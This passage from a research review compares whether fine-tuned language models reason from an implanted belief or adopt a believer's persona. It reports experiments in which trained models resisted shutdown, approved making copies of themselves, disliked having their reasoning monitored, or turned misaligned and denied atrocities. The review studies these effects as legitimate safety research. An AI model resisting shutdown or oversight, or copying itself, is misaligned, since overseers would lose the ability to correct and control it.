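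Balesni and colleagues found that written reasoning helps with inference on two-step questions, so it should raise α. It might also raise β, because a model speaking as a typical determinist could write out that person's favourite arguments, but this is conjecture.

The way training stores a fact also affects whether a model can reason with it. Shi (2026), in *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them*, taught models new facts, such as that a person was now a citizen of Japan, and then asked for the head of state of that person's country. After ordinary fine-tuning, Qwen2.5-7B could state the new facts, but without written reasoning it answered only 30% of such questions correctly, compared with 54% for facts it already knew.

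Shi found that the model had learned to say "Japan" while its internal representation of "her country" had hardly moved towards Japan. Training that representation to match the one the model forms when it reads the word "Japan" raised the score to 71%. Two models may therefore assert a belief equally readily but differ in α. Determinism is a more complicated belief than a change of citizenship, so the same training might not work for it.

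More training may favour the persona over reasoning from the belief. In Schreiber and Goldstein's experiments, models had learned an average of 93% of the coding task by the last checkpoint before misalignment appeared. This could mean that a persona effect develops late, or a single growing quantity has to reach a higher level before misaligned answers become common. Researchers have yet to track implied and associated views together while training a model on one belief.

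Wu and colleagues compared first-person and third-person data by presenting the same sentences in four ways. In Llama-3.1-8B, the trained belief spread to other kinds of question most when the sentences were the model's own replies (22.0 percentage points). It spread less when they were another person's thoughts (16.5), entries in the model's own thought record (13.8) or examples on a therapy worksheet (11.2). The order was the same in two other models.

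Grammatical person cannot be the whole explanation, since the first-person thought record had less effect than the third-person report. Wu and colleagues attribute the difference to whether the model produces the sentences as its own replies. That fits a persona effect, but the trained models' judgements about Jordan, a person who never appeared in training, changed about as much as their judgements about themselves. The models may have learned something about people in general, or taken on a persona with the same outlook on everyone.

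## Do the changes follow from the belief or match its typical holders?

If nobody holds a belief, a model trained on it cannot copy the opinions of people who do. An experimenter used this idea in a small study of refusals to test whether a model that had learned to state moral views would also decline to help people act against those views, even though its training included no examples of it declining on moral grounds.

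### A religion with no believers

The experimenter first tried an existing religion, Catholicism, with a 12-billion-parameter base model from Mistral. Catholic ethics forbids some things that chatbots normally help with, so new refusals were unlikely to come from chatbot transcripts in the pre-training text. The model trained on 6,000 exchanges of three kinds:

- ordinary factual questions and answers (45%)
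- questions answered from a Catholic point of view, such as whether abortion is always wrong, with no refusals among the answers (45%)
- refusals for reasons unrelated to morality, such as an unclear question or a lack of current information (10%)

As judged by another language model, the trained model refused 80% of about 40 requests that went against Catholic ethics and 8% of 40 requests meant to be unrelated to Catholicism. When the experimenter excluded non-moral refusals, the rate for requests that went against Catholic ethics fell to 17%.

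A supporter of the inference route could argue that without those examples the model still recognised the requests as wrong, but had not learned that it could refuse. The experimenter preferred an explanation based on simulation, in which the model imitates someone who tries to answer every question, however garbled. Such a person is unusually compliant and would probably not object on moral grounds either. Both explanations predict the drop from 80% to 17%.

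The refusals are implied views, since they follow from the moral teaching and the bridge premise that one should not help others do wrong. But the pre-training text describes many Catholics who decline to do what their Church forbids, so a model could produce the same refusals by imitating them.

The experimenter therefore invented a religion called Gramenism, which holds that God's life runs through all grasses and that evil enters the world through monoculture. Gramenism forbids single-grain bread, single-grain alcohol and habitually eating alone. After training on about 12,000 exchanges, with Gramenist answers in place of the Catholic ones, the model refused about 60% of the requests that broke Gramenist rules. Some of its failures seemed to come from errors about the religion. For example, it gave one user a recipe for single-grain bread, apparently on the assumption that Gramenists were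 fond of it.

The pre-training text contained no examples of Gramenists refusing anything, so the model can't have been repeating refusals from it. It had to get from "this bread is forbidden" to "I should not help someone bake it". This is a short step, because the training answers covered the dietary rules, but the model took it in cases those answers did not include.

The experiment is flawed because another language model, DeepSeek V3, wrote the answers in the voice of a Gramenist. The trained model therefore learned both what Gramenists believe and how to speak as a devout person. Devout people of many religions decline to help with what their religion forbids. A model could refuse the same requests by combining this stereotype with a new list of forbidden things.

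The model usually answered unrelated questions without mentioning religion, which is weak evidence against a devout persona that was always active. A better test would check for views that are common among religious people but don't follow from the model's doctrines. Gramenism has no doctrine on abortion or gambling, so if the Gramenist model became stricter about them, it would probably be drawing on a stereotype of religious people. Researchers could also train the model on documents by many kinds of writer that state the doctrines as facts, so that it had no single believer to imitate.

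### Beliefs about the self

With Gramenism, the experimenter wrote the rules that the answers should follow. Wu and colleagues took their rules from Beck's cognitive model, the theory behind cognitive behavioural therapy. In this model, a core belief such as "I am incapable" affects a person's rules for living, what they notice and remember, how they explain events and how they cope.

The researchers measured these levels with a questionnaire about 96 everyday situations. Each situation came with six replies, three based on the beliefs of being worthless, unlovable or incapable, and three based on their opposites. Training covered only immediate reactions to events such as a late bus, but the rate of choosing replies that matched the trained belief rose at five other levels, by 14 to 24 percentage points from about 17%.

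The belief implies some of these changes more directly than others. A person who is incapable has reason to explain a failure by a lack of ability, and explanations of this kind rose by 10 to 24 points. Being incapable doesn't imply noticing or remembering failures more than successes, but people who hold the belief tend to do this, and the tendency rose by 8 to 21 points. The levels closest to a restatement of the belief rose most, by 19 to 32 points. Beck's theory describes how believers tend to think, not what their beliefs logically entail, so its success in predicting the changes is compatible with the persona route.

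General negativity explains only part of the effect. Three beliefs share each tone, so if training had changed only the tone, the trained belief would have accounted for a third of the replies with that tone, but it accounted for 46–52%. The exception was training on "unlovable", which increased replies expressing worthlessness more than replies expressing unlovability. The clinicians who checked the questionnaire also confused these two beliefs more than any other negative pair.

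People's answers to a shorter version of the questionnaire provide a rough profile of typical holders. Among 515 adults in China, those who chose one negative belief at one level were almost as likely to choose a different negative belief at another level as to choose the same one. A model that copied such people should have gained all three negative beliefs almost equally, but training on "worthless" or "incapable" raised the trained belief most. This is some evidence that the content of the belief mattered. However, most of the respondents were not depressed, and models learn about people who feel incapable from text, which may describe people who hold that belief with less of the other two.

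The "incapable" models tended to answer "I don't know" to questions they could answer. This could follow from the belief, because someone who is incapable should doubt their own answers, but it is also what an insecure character would say. The models probably weren't copying the phrase from their training data, because it appeared in only 4 of the 343 training replies for "incapable" and in 5 of those for "worthless", which had a smaller effect. Models trained on "worthless" were less likely than "worthy" ones to state a need of their own, by 12.5 to 15.3 points in four of the five sets of models and by 7 in the other. Contrary to one prediction, models with positive beliefs accepted unfavourable deals more often than models with negative ones.

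The comparison with a person called Sam is hard to explain by the inference route, because Sam feeling incapable implies nothing about the model. When the training text presented the reactions as Sam's thoughts, the models' choices about themselves still shifted about three-quarters to four-fifths as much as when the reactions were their own replies. Whose belief it was did have a small effect. Training on Sam's thoughts moved the models' view of Sam more than their view of themselves, and training on their own replies did the opposite, but the difference was only 2 to 4 points.

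The belief also persisted, though more weakly, when the model changed roles. During training, the instruction described the model as an ordinary person talking with a counsellor. With a standard assistant instruction, or none, the shift was 44–88% as large. The belief could have persisted because the model had learned a claim, or because training had altered something that its characters share.

Wu and colleagues measured how training changed the models' average internal activity on just 12 questions, all from the trained level. Adding this change to an untrained model's activity also shifted its choices at the other levels, by up to 30–60% as much as training had. This links the levels to a common cause but doesn't show whether the added activity represents a claim or a character. Prompts that assigned the belief, most of them by describing a persona, reproduced the changes in behaviour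 in 14 of 16 combinations of task and model, so a persona is enough to produce most of these changes.

### From economics to unrelated politics

The clearest examples of associated views come from training on political and cultural opinions. In *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on answers to 200 economics questions. One version of the answers favoured free markets and the other leaned left. Both used dry academic prose and did not name parties or politicians.

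The researchers then asked about topics far from economics, and another model scored the political lean of the answers from 0 to 1. On average, the right-leaning training moved these answers 0.19 to the right and the left-leaning training moved them 0.17 to the left. The changed answers fall into three groups:

- **Implied views.** Opposition to environmental regulation follows from free-market economics if one adds the premise that such rules usually cost more than they achieve.
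- **Associated views.** Answers about criminal justice, cultural taste, food and holidays also moved, and free-market economics says little about any of these.
- **Neither.** When the researchers asked about physical directions, such as which way to turn at a fork, the original model chose options like "right", "clockwise" and "starboard" 47% of the time. This rose to 54% after right-leaning training and fell to 42% after left-leaning training. Conservatives are not known for turning right at forks, so the likely cause is an association between words.

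The last group calls for caution in interpreting the others. If word associations can change which way a model turns, they may also contribute to its answers about crime, without the model reasoning from a belief or adopting a persona.

A second set of experiments used training data that contained almost no argument but still suggested a recognisable type of person. Graham and colleagues trained models on 100 answers about musical taste, expressing a preference either for country music or for pop, indie and hip-hop. The models' political answers diverged much as they had after the economics training. On 85 prompts that probed for hard-right views, the country-music model scored 0.65 for extremity, compared with 0.28 for the free-market model and 0.09 for the original. If the models had mainly been reasoning from their training data, the economics answers should have had the larger effect,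 because much more follows from them.

The political shift also weakened when the researchers rewrote the economics answers in a chatbot's friendly style but kept the content. This is hard to explain if the model was only drawing inferences from the content, but it makes sense if the model associates academic prose with an opinionated economist and the chatbot style with the familiar Assistant persona.

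The resulting personas were more specific than "left-wing" or "right-wing". A model trained to be snobbish about classical music gave a right-wing answer about transgender people but moved left on the environment. The free-market model engaged with race science when a question presented it academically, but resisted conspiracy theories. Graham and colleagues do not yet know the mechanism, but they say the models seem to adopt personas based on the details of the data.

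Some of the results don't fit a single character. The free-market model's extremity score also rose on prompts that probed for hard-left views, from 0.11 to 0.31. A conservative economist would be unlikely to endorse those views, so the training may also have weakened the model's general caution. The effect on political lean was much smaller in another model, Gemma-3 12B. Mixing in an equal amount of ordinary assistant data roughly halved the leftward shift. With the same mix, right-leaning training produced a significant shift in only two of ten political categories.

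Terry's models, trained to support regional sports teams, did not diverge in this way, perhaps because training a model to have a taste shifts its political views only when that taste is a strong sign of political identity.

How far a view spreads may also depend on the form of the training data. *Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning* reports that training on liberal or conservative conversations changed models' answers to broader questions, with smaller effects on more distant topics, and also changed their behaviour on a gender-bias task. Training on synthetic documents about factory farming, the gig economy and medical overdiagnosis changed the models' answers to directly related questions, but not their answers to loosely related ones or their behaviour on other tasks.

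This pattern would be expected if the models were adopting a believer's persona, because conversations train a model to speak as the believer, while documents mostly describe a world. But the conversations and documents also covered different topics, which might explain the difference. The result is not good evidence that the models reasoned from the belief either, because if the documents had changed what the models believed, some of the consequences should have appeared too.

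### Biographical facts that suggest a speaker

Weird generalisation is a broad change in a model's character after training on narrow and often harmless data. Jan Betley and colleagues described it in 2025, and their examples include the model that learned archaic bird names and an experiment involving Adolf Hitler. *In-context learning alone can induce weird generalisation*, by Berczi, Kim and colleagues, describes the experiment's method and repeats it with 90 harmless facts, phrased as answers to personal questions. In one answer, the speaker says they were born in Austria near the German border. No single fact identifies Hitler, but models trained on the facts say they are Hitler and give harmful answers to unrelated questions.

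Being born in Austria does not imply any view of how to rule the world, so the changed opinions are associated with the facts rather than implied by them. But the model first has to infer whom the facts describe, much as other models inferred that City 50337 was Paris. The result therefore partly fits both routes, because the model infers who is speaking and then adopts that speaker's opinions without deriving them from the facts.

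Berczi and colleagues found that, without fine-tuning, Llama 3.3 70B identified as Hitler half the time when the prompt contained only about six of the facts. Its alignment score on five unrelated questions fell from about 92 to 53 out of 100. On a broader set of 38 questions, it fell from 91 to 74.

The same method failed with three other datasets from the original work, on German cities, Israeli dishes and bird names. Even 90 examples in the prompt produced essentially no change of persona. Berczi and colleagues suggest that the examples have to fit a coherent character who is well represented in the pre-training text. This supports the persona explanation for Hitler but makes the bird-name result harder to explain. Fine-tuning on the bird names did have broad effects, so training must either elicit characters that a prompt cannot or work partly in another way.

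When a commenter tried to repeat the experiment, Llama's responses often identified the questions as an apparent attempt to build a profile of someone, then described that person's likely views on gender instead of expressing them. One of the researchers agreed that persona changes caused by prompts are largely role-play, and said that early experiments suggest the fine-tuned personas are deeper. If so, prompting is a quick way to find out which character a dataset suggests, but a poor substitute for training a belief.

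Graham and colleagues reached a similar conclusion by giving the original GPT-4.1 five of their training examples in a prompt. On economics questions, this reproduced most of the effect of fine-tuning. On distant topics, the prompts usually shifted answers in the same direction as fine-tuning, but by much less.

### Models that claim to be conscious

Few direct tests use metaphysical beliefs. The closest ones use beliefs about what the model itself is, which are harder to separate from a persona than a belief in determinism would be.

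According to *When AI Says It Feels*, the models that Chua and colleagues trained to claim consciousness also began to express dislike of having their reasoning monitored, sadness about being shut down, and a desire for lasting memory and autonomy. They also claimed to deserve moral consideration. None of these preferences appeared in the training text, and the models remained cooperative on practical tasks.

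The claim to moral consideration is the strongest candidate for an implied view, since many people accept the premise that conscious beings deserve it. Sadness about shutdown needs two further premises, that shutdown ends the model's experience and that more experience would be good for it. The wish for autonomy is closer to an associated view, because a conscious being can be content to work under supervision. The dislike of monitoring is also closer to an associated view, unless one adds a premise about privacy. Fictional machines that say they are conscious often want autonomy and dislike being monitored.

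If the models inferred their preferences from the belief, as one view holds, its defenders can point out that each preference becomes reasonable once the right premises are added. Those who think the models adopted a persona will still ask why they supplied exactly the premises that fictional machines would accept. To answer that, researchers would have to test those premises separately, for example by asking the original model whether a conscious being should object to monitoring.

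Graham and colleagues used this case to check their prompting method. Putting five training examples in a prompt produced the preferences 27.4% of the time on average, close to the fine-tuned model's 31.5%. A prompt that assigned the persona directly produced them 82.3% of the time. The fine-tuned model's lower rate fits a partial change of persona, but it also fits a model that believed it was conscious and drew only some of the possible conclusions.

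In *Inducing language models to assert their own consciousness restores human beliefs*, Kim, Street and colleagues (2026) did not train three small models but steered them along a direction that made them agree more that they were conscious. Belief in God rose from 4.58 to 5.01 on a scale from 1 to 6, and belief in life after death rose from −0.73 to +0.53 on a scale from −1 (no) to +1 (yes).

Neither belief follows from the premise that a chatbot is conscious. The researchers note that people who see minds in non-human things also tend to hold spiritual beliefs, so these look like associated views. But the models' ratings of how much mind various things have, from 0 to 10, do not match the human profile:

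| What the models rated | Before steering | After steering | Average human rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model itself | 2.2 | 7.0 | – |
| Chatbots | 2.4 | 7.0 | 2.6 |
| Technology | 1.9 | 6.8 | 1.9 |
| Natural things other than animals | 2.3 | 7.0 | 2.4 |
| Animals | 4.0 | 7.5 | 6.3 |
| Humans | 7.0 | 7.1 | – |

The higher rating for chatbots follows easily from a model's belief that it is conscious, because the model is a chatbot. The ratings for technology and natural things don't follow as easily, and they moved far away from what people say. After steering, the models rated nearly everything about 7. This suggests an indiscriminate tendency to attribute minds, with little sign of careful reasoning or of a typical human believer.

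### What a model takes itself to be

Hao and Ho (2026), in *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models*, came closer to a direct test. They taught five open models one of five answers to what "I" refers to: the model's weights, the running process, the whole model family, its goal or its preferences. They trained each version on 1,200 short exchanges, which also explained when such a self would continue or end. For example, a self defined as the model's weights ends when no copy of those weights exists. Another language model checked that the exchanges contained no preferences, intentions, value judgements or claims about consciousness.

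In the main test, a maintainer proposed permanently ending one of the five things and leaving the rest alone. In another test, the maintainer proposed shutting the model down and handing its work to either an identical system or an unrelated one. The researchers also asked whether an identical system running elsewhere was the model itself. The table gives averages over the five models.

| What "I" refers to | Change in how often the model refused to let it end | Called an identical system itself | Accepted an identical replacement | Accepted an unrelated replacement |
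|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | – | under 1% | 47% | 58% |
| Weights | +45 points | 70% | 74% | 18% |
| Running process | +52 points | 0% | 11% | 5% |
| Model family | +27 points | 39% | 74% | 28% |
| Goal | +8 points | 80% | 95% | 52% |
| Preferences | +24 points | 83% | 84% | 13% |

In 14 of the 20 cases where the proposal would end something other than the self they were trained to identify with, the models refused less often than before, so they did not become more protective of everything. The models that identified with their weights objected to losing every copy, but usually accepted being shut down if the same weights would keep running elsewhere. The models that identified with the running process rejected both, since either would end the process.

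This is the best evidence for the inference route among these experiments. The models' answers depended on what each definition implied about survival, whereas a character who simply feared shutdown would resist it whoever took over. Also, hardly anyone in the pre-training text could have held these exact beliefs about being a weight file or a goal. The inference was short, though, because the training exchanges had already stated when each kind of self ends.

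The definitions also leave out the premise that the model's own survival is worth protecting. Without it, the fact that an event would end the model does not imply that the model should oppose the event. The training exchanges did not contain this premise, so the models must have supplied it themselves. Most people and fictional characters want to survive, so a defender of the persona route can say that the premise came from a general profile of beings with a self. The models would then have reasoned from a new belief and a desire taken from that profile, which is one of the blends that a cascade would produce.

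Another result is harder to explain as inference from the belief. The untrained models approved a proposal to make a useless extra copy of themselves 15% of the time. Among models trained on the four kinds of self that can exist in several places at once, approval rose to 42–53%, although no definition includes the claim that more copies are better. Approval for copying an unrelated system also rose, from 0% to 16–29%, so part of the change was a greater tolerance for copying in general. Hao and Ho used one training run per version and measured choices between fixed options, so the exact figures may not be stable.

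### What changes when only the role changes

The persona route requires that giving a model a new persona can change its view of the world without any argument for the new view. Lopez-Sola, Chandaria and Laukkonen (2026), in *Worldviews in Large Language Models*, tested this by using one-sentence instructions to tell eight models that they were an AI agent, a philosopher, a tax accountant or a tax accountant who helps clients evade taxes. They then asked the models 42 questions about topics such as human nature, free will, knowledge and what reality is made of.

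The philosopher moved towards the view that reality is spiritual, and the tax accountant moved towards support for hierarchical authority. Both accountants became more likely to put humans above the rest of nature. None of these views follows from a person's job, so the changes reflect almost entirely what is associated with the job. The tax evader changed more answers than the honest accountant, especially on moral and social questions.

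The same sentences had little effect on a second questionnaire, which asked whether the world is good, safe, enticing and alive. Lopez-Sola and colleagues argue that models have a worldview that lies deeper than any persona, and that a persona only makes some of that worldview's beliefs more prominent. The stable answers fit this idea. However, a one-sentence role is a weak intervention, and a belief may stay the same because the role has no stereotype about it, just as accountants are not known for any particular view on whether the world is enticing.

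A longer prompt, which contained 171 words about mindfulness, emptiness, non-duality and care for all beings but assigned no role, changed more, shifting over half of the positions on the worldview questionnaire. One of the largest shifts was towards determinism. A model could have reasoned its way there from emptiness, which in Buddhist thought means roughly that nothing exists independently of its causes and conditions. It could also have begun to answer like people who write about meditation, some of whom doubt that there is a self that chooses freely.

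Lopez-Sola and colleagues acknowledge that showing what worldviews cause would require changing a model's worldview while holding its persona fixed. They add that this may be difficult if the persona depends on the worldview.

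## Does the model hold the belief or only voice it for a character?

An actor can say on stage that earlier causes fix every choice without believing it, and a model trained on determinism might do the same. Beliefs are stable by the definition used here, whereas a claim that a model only voices for a character should tend to disappear when someone challenges it, the task changes or another character speaks.

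For a model to change its other answers by reasoning from a belief, it must treat the belief as true, and researchers have several ways to check whether it does. But showing that the model holds the belief would not show that reasoning caused the changes, since the model could have acquired the belief along with a persona.

### Testing the depth of an implanted belief

Slocum and colleagues define belief depth as the degree to which an implanted claim behaves like something the model learned in pre-training. They implanted 24 false claims in Llama 3.3 70B, one at a time. Some were plausible news stories, such as Indonesia withdrawing its application to join the BRICS group of countries. Others contradicted basic science, such as a law of gravity in which the force weakens with the cube of distance instead of the square. The researchers compared synthetic document fine-tuning with a persuasive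 system prompt and with small edits to the weights involved in recalling a fact.

The first test measured generality, which is whether a model uses the claim when nobody mentions it. For example, one task for the claim that cakes bake at 450°F was to write the software for a smart oven. Models trained on documents usually acted on the false claims, and so did models that were only prompted, but the edited models mostly did not.

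The prompted models did much worse on robustness, or whether a model keeps to the claim under pressure. The researchers told each model that it had just been trained on something false and should answer from common sense. They also asked it to find the error in a text containing the claim, and had another model argue against the claim for four turns. The prompted models often gave up the claim, while the document-trained ones usually kept it, and some tried to persuade the opposing model by citing details of the invented world. Longer reasoning made little difference. Qwen3-32B, trained on the baking claim, recalled that 350°F is the common advice but still settled on 450°F.

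Models more easily abandoned claims that contradict basic knowledge. A model trained on the new law of gravity used it to solve physics problems, but called it false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. This result fits two explanations. The model may have held the belief weakly and drawn on better-established knowledge when asked for criticism, or it may have been voicing the law for an imagined physics textbook and stopped when the task called for a critic.

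For plausible claims, these tests rule out a shallow performance that the model drops at the first objection. But they challenge only the Assistant and don't have the model write as another speaker. An Assistant character who sincerely believed that cakes bake at 450°F would write that temperature into the oven's software and defend it in a debate, so the tests can't show whether the belief belongs to one stable character or to everything the network writes. Some of the measured generalization may also be recall, since the synthetic documents describe likely consequences of each claim.

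### Playing people from the past

*When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* tests the difference more directly, using characters who held beliefs now known to be false. Its 15 personas are ten historical figures, such as Charles Darwin and Marie Curie, and five general types, such as a chronicler in ancient Athens. For each persona, a language model wrote 120 false statements that the person would probably have accepted and 120 on similar topics that the person would have rejected. For example, Darwin would probably have accepted that a "luminiferous aether" carries light.

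Every statement in both sets is false today. A model that merely became worse at telling true from false should start to represent both sets as true, whereas a model that adopted Darwin's worldview should do so mainly for the statements Darwin would have accepted. The paper uses this contrast to approximate Chalmers's distinction between playing a character and realising one.

The researchers gave models these personas by several methods. Persona fine-tuning trained the model on 300 answers written in character. Open Character Training taught the model to prefer answers that fitted a short description of the character's voice and worldview, then trained it on the character's reflections about itself. For comparison, they also produced emergent misalignment by training a model on bad medical advice.

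They then applied a truth probe and rescaled its scores so that false statements averaged 0 and true ones averaged 1. They also ran two behavioural tests. In one, the model's first reply already contained the false claim, and the user responded that many experts disagreed. In the other, the user asked a further question whose answer depended on the claim. The table shows the results for Llama 3.3 70B.

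| Training | Rise on the truth scale | Defended the claim | Reasoned from the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persona fine-tuning | 0.05 | 14% | 35% |
| Character training | 0.124 (measured differently) | 62% | 70% |
| Emergent misalignment | 0.28 | 56% | 82% |

After persona fine-tuning, the model identified itself as the character in 98% of its answers to questions about who it was. But it usually abandoned the character's false beliefs after a single objection, often while still speaking in character. It defended 65% of the true statements that the character would have accepted, so it was not giving way to every challenge.

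This is good evidence that a model can adopt a persona without adopting the persona's beliefs, as the separateness view predicts. A supporter of the simulator view could reply that the model was playing an assistant who was playing Darwin, since the persona fine-tuned models received a system prompt naming the character during the tests. An assistant following such a prompt has no reason to change its own beliefs about the aether.

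Role-play had a small effect on the truth probe. System prompts that assigned a persona lowered the scores of every kind of statement, but lowered those of accepted falsehoods least. Much of this effect may have little to do with the particular person. Putting 32 biographical facts about the person in the prompt instead widened the gap between accepted and rejected falsehoods by 0.88 in the probe's original units. Facts about other historical people widened it by 0.67, and encyclopedia-style passages by 0.33. In a smaller model, though, only facts about the right person widened the gap.

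The probe might have been detecting what a character would say instead of what is true. To check, the researchers trained another classifier to separate the accepted falsehoods from the rejected ones. It was right 95% of the time, but the direction it used was almost unrelated to the truth direction (their cosine similarity was −0.003, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated).

So the truth probe was probably not measuring what people of the period would endorse. But the rejected falsehoods included fabricated historical events, whereas the accepted ones were real misconceptions. The second classifier may have learned to tell these kinds of statement apart, so its success does not show that the model represents what Darwin in particular would accept.

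Character training had a deeper effect, though its size is uncertain. The 0.124 in the table is the difference between accepted and rejected falsehoods at layer 30, whereas the other figures are increases over the original model. Layer 30 is also a doubtful place to measure, because the paper reports that a probe trained on plain text did no better than chance on chat-formatted text around this layer. At layer 56, where the probe worked, the difference was 0.20 after character training and −0.03 after persona fine-tuning. The character-trained models also denied modern truths 37.5 percentage points more often than the original model did, so they had begun to lose beliefs their characters lacked as well as gain beliefs their characters held.

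### Why emergent misalignment goes deeper than role-play

Emergent misalignment changed the truth probe's scores more than playing historical characters did. One might have expected it to look like role-play inside the network, because Marks and colleagues explain it as a change in the Assistant's character, and Drake and Eberstadt (2026) found a persona direction with a causal role in it in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*.

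The researchers trained one copy of Llama on 7,049 examples of bad medical advice and another on the same number of answers in the voice of the mathematician Ada Lovelace. The relevant falsehoods rose by 0.44 in the misaligned medical copy and by 0.17 in the Lovelace copy. The medical copy defended 46% of its claims, and the Lovelace copy defended 3%. Because both copies were trained on the same number of examples, the amount of training does not explain these differences.

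The rise of 0.28 in the main experiment is an average over statements that deny historical atrocities and statements that praise the people responsible. Bad medical advice does not imply that the Holocaust was exaggerated, so the model can't have reached this view by reasoning from the medical claims in its training data. But training still changed how it represents historical fact. A high score on a truth probe is therefore no evidence that a model inferred a belief from its training data, because anything that makes the model sound like a worse person can also raise the score.

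The researchers suggest that role-play selects a persona the model already contains, while emergent misalignment partly reshapes the model's worldview. On the simulator view, the Assistant could instead be playing a role in the first case and be changed itself in the second. The persona fine-tuned models spoke as Darwin because a prompt told them to, whereas the misaligned models gave harmful answers without being told to play a villain. If a truth probe detects what the Assistant accepts as true, changing the Assistant should alter the probe's readings more than having it play a role.

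Some of the details fit neither account well. Many of the statements are moral judgements, such as the claim that Hitler was a visionary leader, so the probe may partly reflect approval. But denials of well-documented events rose just as much, by 0.29. These denials also rose by 0.23 in another model, which had been trained on insecure code. In that model, statements in favour of AI dominating humans fell by 0.36 and statements in favour of betrayal fell by 0.31, although a consistent villain persona should have raised both.

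The behavioural results need similar caution. The rates of 56% and 82% cover 13 topics, including harmless ones such as geography, where the model also often defended falsehoods even though the truth scores of those falsehoods hardly changed. Stubbornness may explain some of this, but a merely stubborn model would defend true statements as readily as false ones, and this model defended only 35% of the true ones. It looks more like the model was playing a contrarian character than that it sincerely believed the falsehoods.

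### A false belief that the documents attribute to Qwen3

The clearest way to separate voicing a claim from believing it is to tell a model that it believes something false. *To what extent is Qwen3-32B predicting its persona?*, a 2026 research note, does this with Qwen3-32B, a chatbot made by Alibaba. One set of documents describes Qwen3 as believing that the enzyme carbonic anhydrase uses magnesium, although the enzyme uses zinc. Users can then ask the model which metal the enzyme uses.

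If the network mainly predicts what Qwen3 would say, it should reproduce the error. If it acts on the persona's aims using everything it has learned, it should answer "zinc", because Qwen3 is supposed to be honest and helpful. The researchers trained the model on about 20,000 documents per belief, mixed with twice as many ordinary ones. They then asked it eight questions about Qwen3's supposed error and eight about the fact itself. They used several system prompts, including ones that identified the model as Qwen3 or as Claude and one that asked it to role-play Qwen3.

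With every prompt, the model said that Qwen3 makes the mistake. It usually made the mistake itself more often when the prompt called it Qwen3 than when the prompt called it Claude, and most often when it was role-playing. In a high-scoring example about another false belief, that a certain group of enzymes does not need lipoic acid, the model invented a chemical mechanism that would make the acid unnecessary when it answered as Qwen3, but correctly explained why the acid is essential when it answered as Claude. The researchers picked these answers because they were extreme, but the answers show that a model can argue for a claim as one character and against it as another.

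An ordinary belief in the claim would not explain this, because the belief should also appear when the prompt says "Claude". That would be true even if the model had overlooked the documents' warnings that the claim was false, as in *Negation Neglect*. The belief did appear under the "Claude" prompt in one test, on the claim that the Great Wall of China is visible from space. This misconception is already common in text, so the result may not reflect Qwen3's persona. In another exception, a harmless false belief about haemoglobin had little effect on the model's answers in either role.

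The persona did not fully determine the answers. The model adopted a false belief less when it could hurt the user. In one experiment, the documents described Qwen3 as believing that nickel carbonyl, a highly toxic compound, forms only in industrial conditions. The model repeated this error less often than the harmless ones. When the researchers put the documents in the prompt instead of training on them, the model still attributed the false belief to Qwen3 but did not adopt it.

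The model also took on the errors more slowly when it wrote out its reasoning. It needed more than 3,000 training steps to reach the false-belief score it had reached within 500 steps without written reasoning. The reasoning may have helped the model use its own knowledge instead of predicting Qwen3's mistakes.

The researchers had expected more imitation and regard the study as a negative result overall. Another of their experiments supports this view. They taught the model facts from 2025, along with the true claim that Qwen3's knowledge ends in October 2024. If the model were faithfully predicting Qwen3's answers, it would decline questions about 2025. It declined only 5% of the time when the prompt said it was Qwen3, compared with 2% when the prompt said it was Claude. It declined 17% of the time when role-playing Qwen3.

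Even the limited imitation could instead result from instruction-following. Developers train chatbots to follow system prompts, so a model may treat "You are Qwen3" as an instruction to behave as the documents describe. The study would then confirm that the model can play a role on request, which is already widely accepted, but would reveal little about how it behaves without that instruction.

The weaker effect for harmful beliefs is just as hard to interpret. The researchers say it makes the simulator look more like something with values, such as an actor who refuses certain lines. A commenter on the note proposed a simpler mechanism, in which one part of the network predicts the persona and another suppresses statements that training discouraged. The effect may also be weaker because the harmful claims were less plausible, although the researchers doubt this.

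### Asserting a falsehood or learning a world where it is true

A model might also assert a claim as itself while still representing it as false. In *Knowingly Wrong*, Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026) tested how this affects the model's character.

Researchers first trained Qwen3.6-27B on harmless wrong answers in mathematics, trivia, cooking and sport, sorted into five levels of wrongness. For example, a mildly wrong answer puts the Eiffel Tower in Madrid, and a very wrong one has it floating in the Gulf of Mexico. As the mathematics training answers went from mildly to extremely wrong, the rate of misaligned answers to unrelated questions rose from 4% to over 60%. The trained models gave wrong answers when they replied freely, but still assigned higher probability to the true answers on multiple-choice questions.

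The researchers then took 12 recent events about which the model strongly preferred the true outcome. For each event, they trained models on two sets of answers asserting the same false outcome:

- **Instructed.** A language model had written these answers after being told to assert the false outcome and never admit that it was false.
- **Immersive.** A language model had written these after reading about a world in which the false outcome was true, including what had happened as a result.

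The trained models saw only the questions and answers, not these instructions. In 11 of the 12 cases, training on the immersive answers caused less misalignment than training on the instructed ones. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues also measured how much belief in the true outcome survived training, using the gap between a truth probe's scores for the true and false outcomes. For the instructed answers, this gap had a correlation of 0.96 with the rate of misaligned answers on one of their two tests.

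They conclude that misalignment seems to come from internal inconsistency, where a model asserts something it still represents as false. This supports a distinction between holding a claim and voicing it, since models that said the same thing about an event behaved differently on other topics.

But the same results fit a persona explanation. Someone who knows the truth and keeps asserting the opposite is usually a liar, so the training may make the model give more weight to dishonest speakers. Suppose that 1% of speakers are liars who would give a particular false answer half the time. If the model treats the answer as certainly false, it might predict that an honest speaker would give it only 1% of the time. Seeing the answer once then raises the probability that the speaker is a liar from 1% to about 34%. If a coherent story leads the model to treat the answer as equally likely to be true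 or false, it might predict that an honest speaker would also give it half the time, and the probability stays at 1%.

On this account, belief and persona are distinct, but a change in what the model believes leads to a change in the persona it adopts. In support of this, researchers measured eight traits in the models trained on wrong answers in the four subjects, using persona vectors, which are internal directions associated with character traits. The models shifted most towards dishonesty, overconfidence and ruthless manipulation.

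However, persona vectors did not distinguish the instructed answers from the immersive ones. Both sets scored higher than true answers on traits such as dishonesty, and by similar amounts. This counts against a simple version of the liar explanation but does not refute it. The researchers measured how the model processed the answers before it was trained on them, when it still took both sets to be false. A difference in character could develop later, as the model comes to believe the immersive answers but not the instructed ones. The eight traits they chose might also not include the relevant one.

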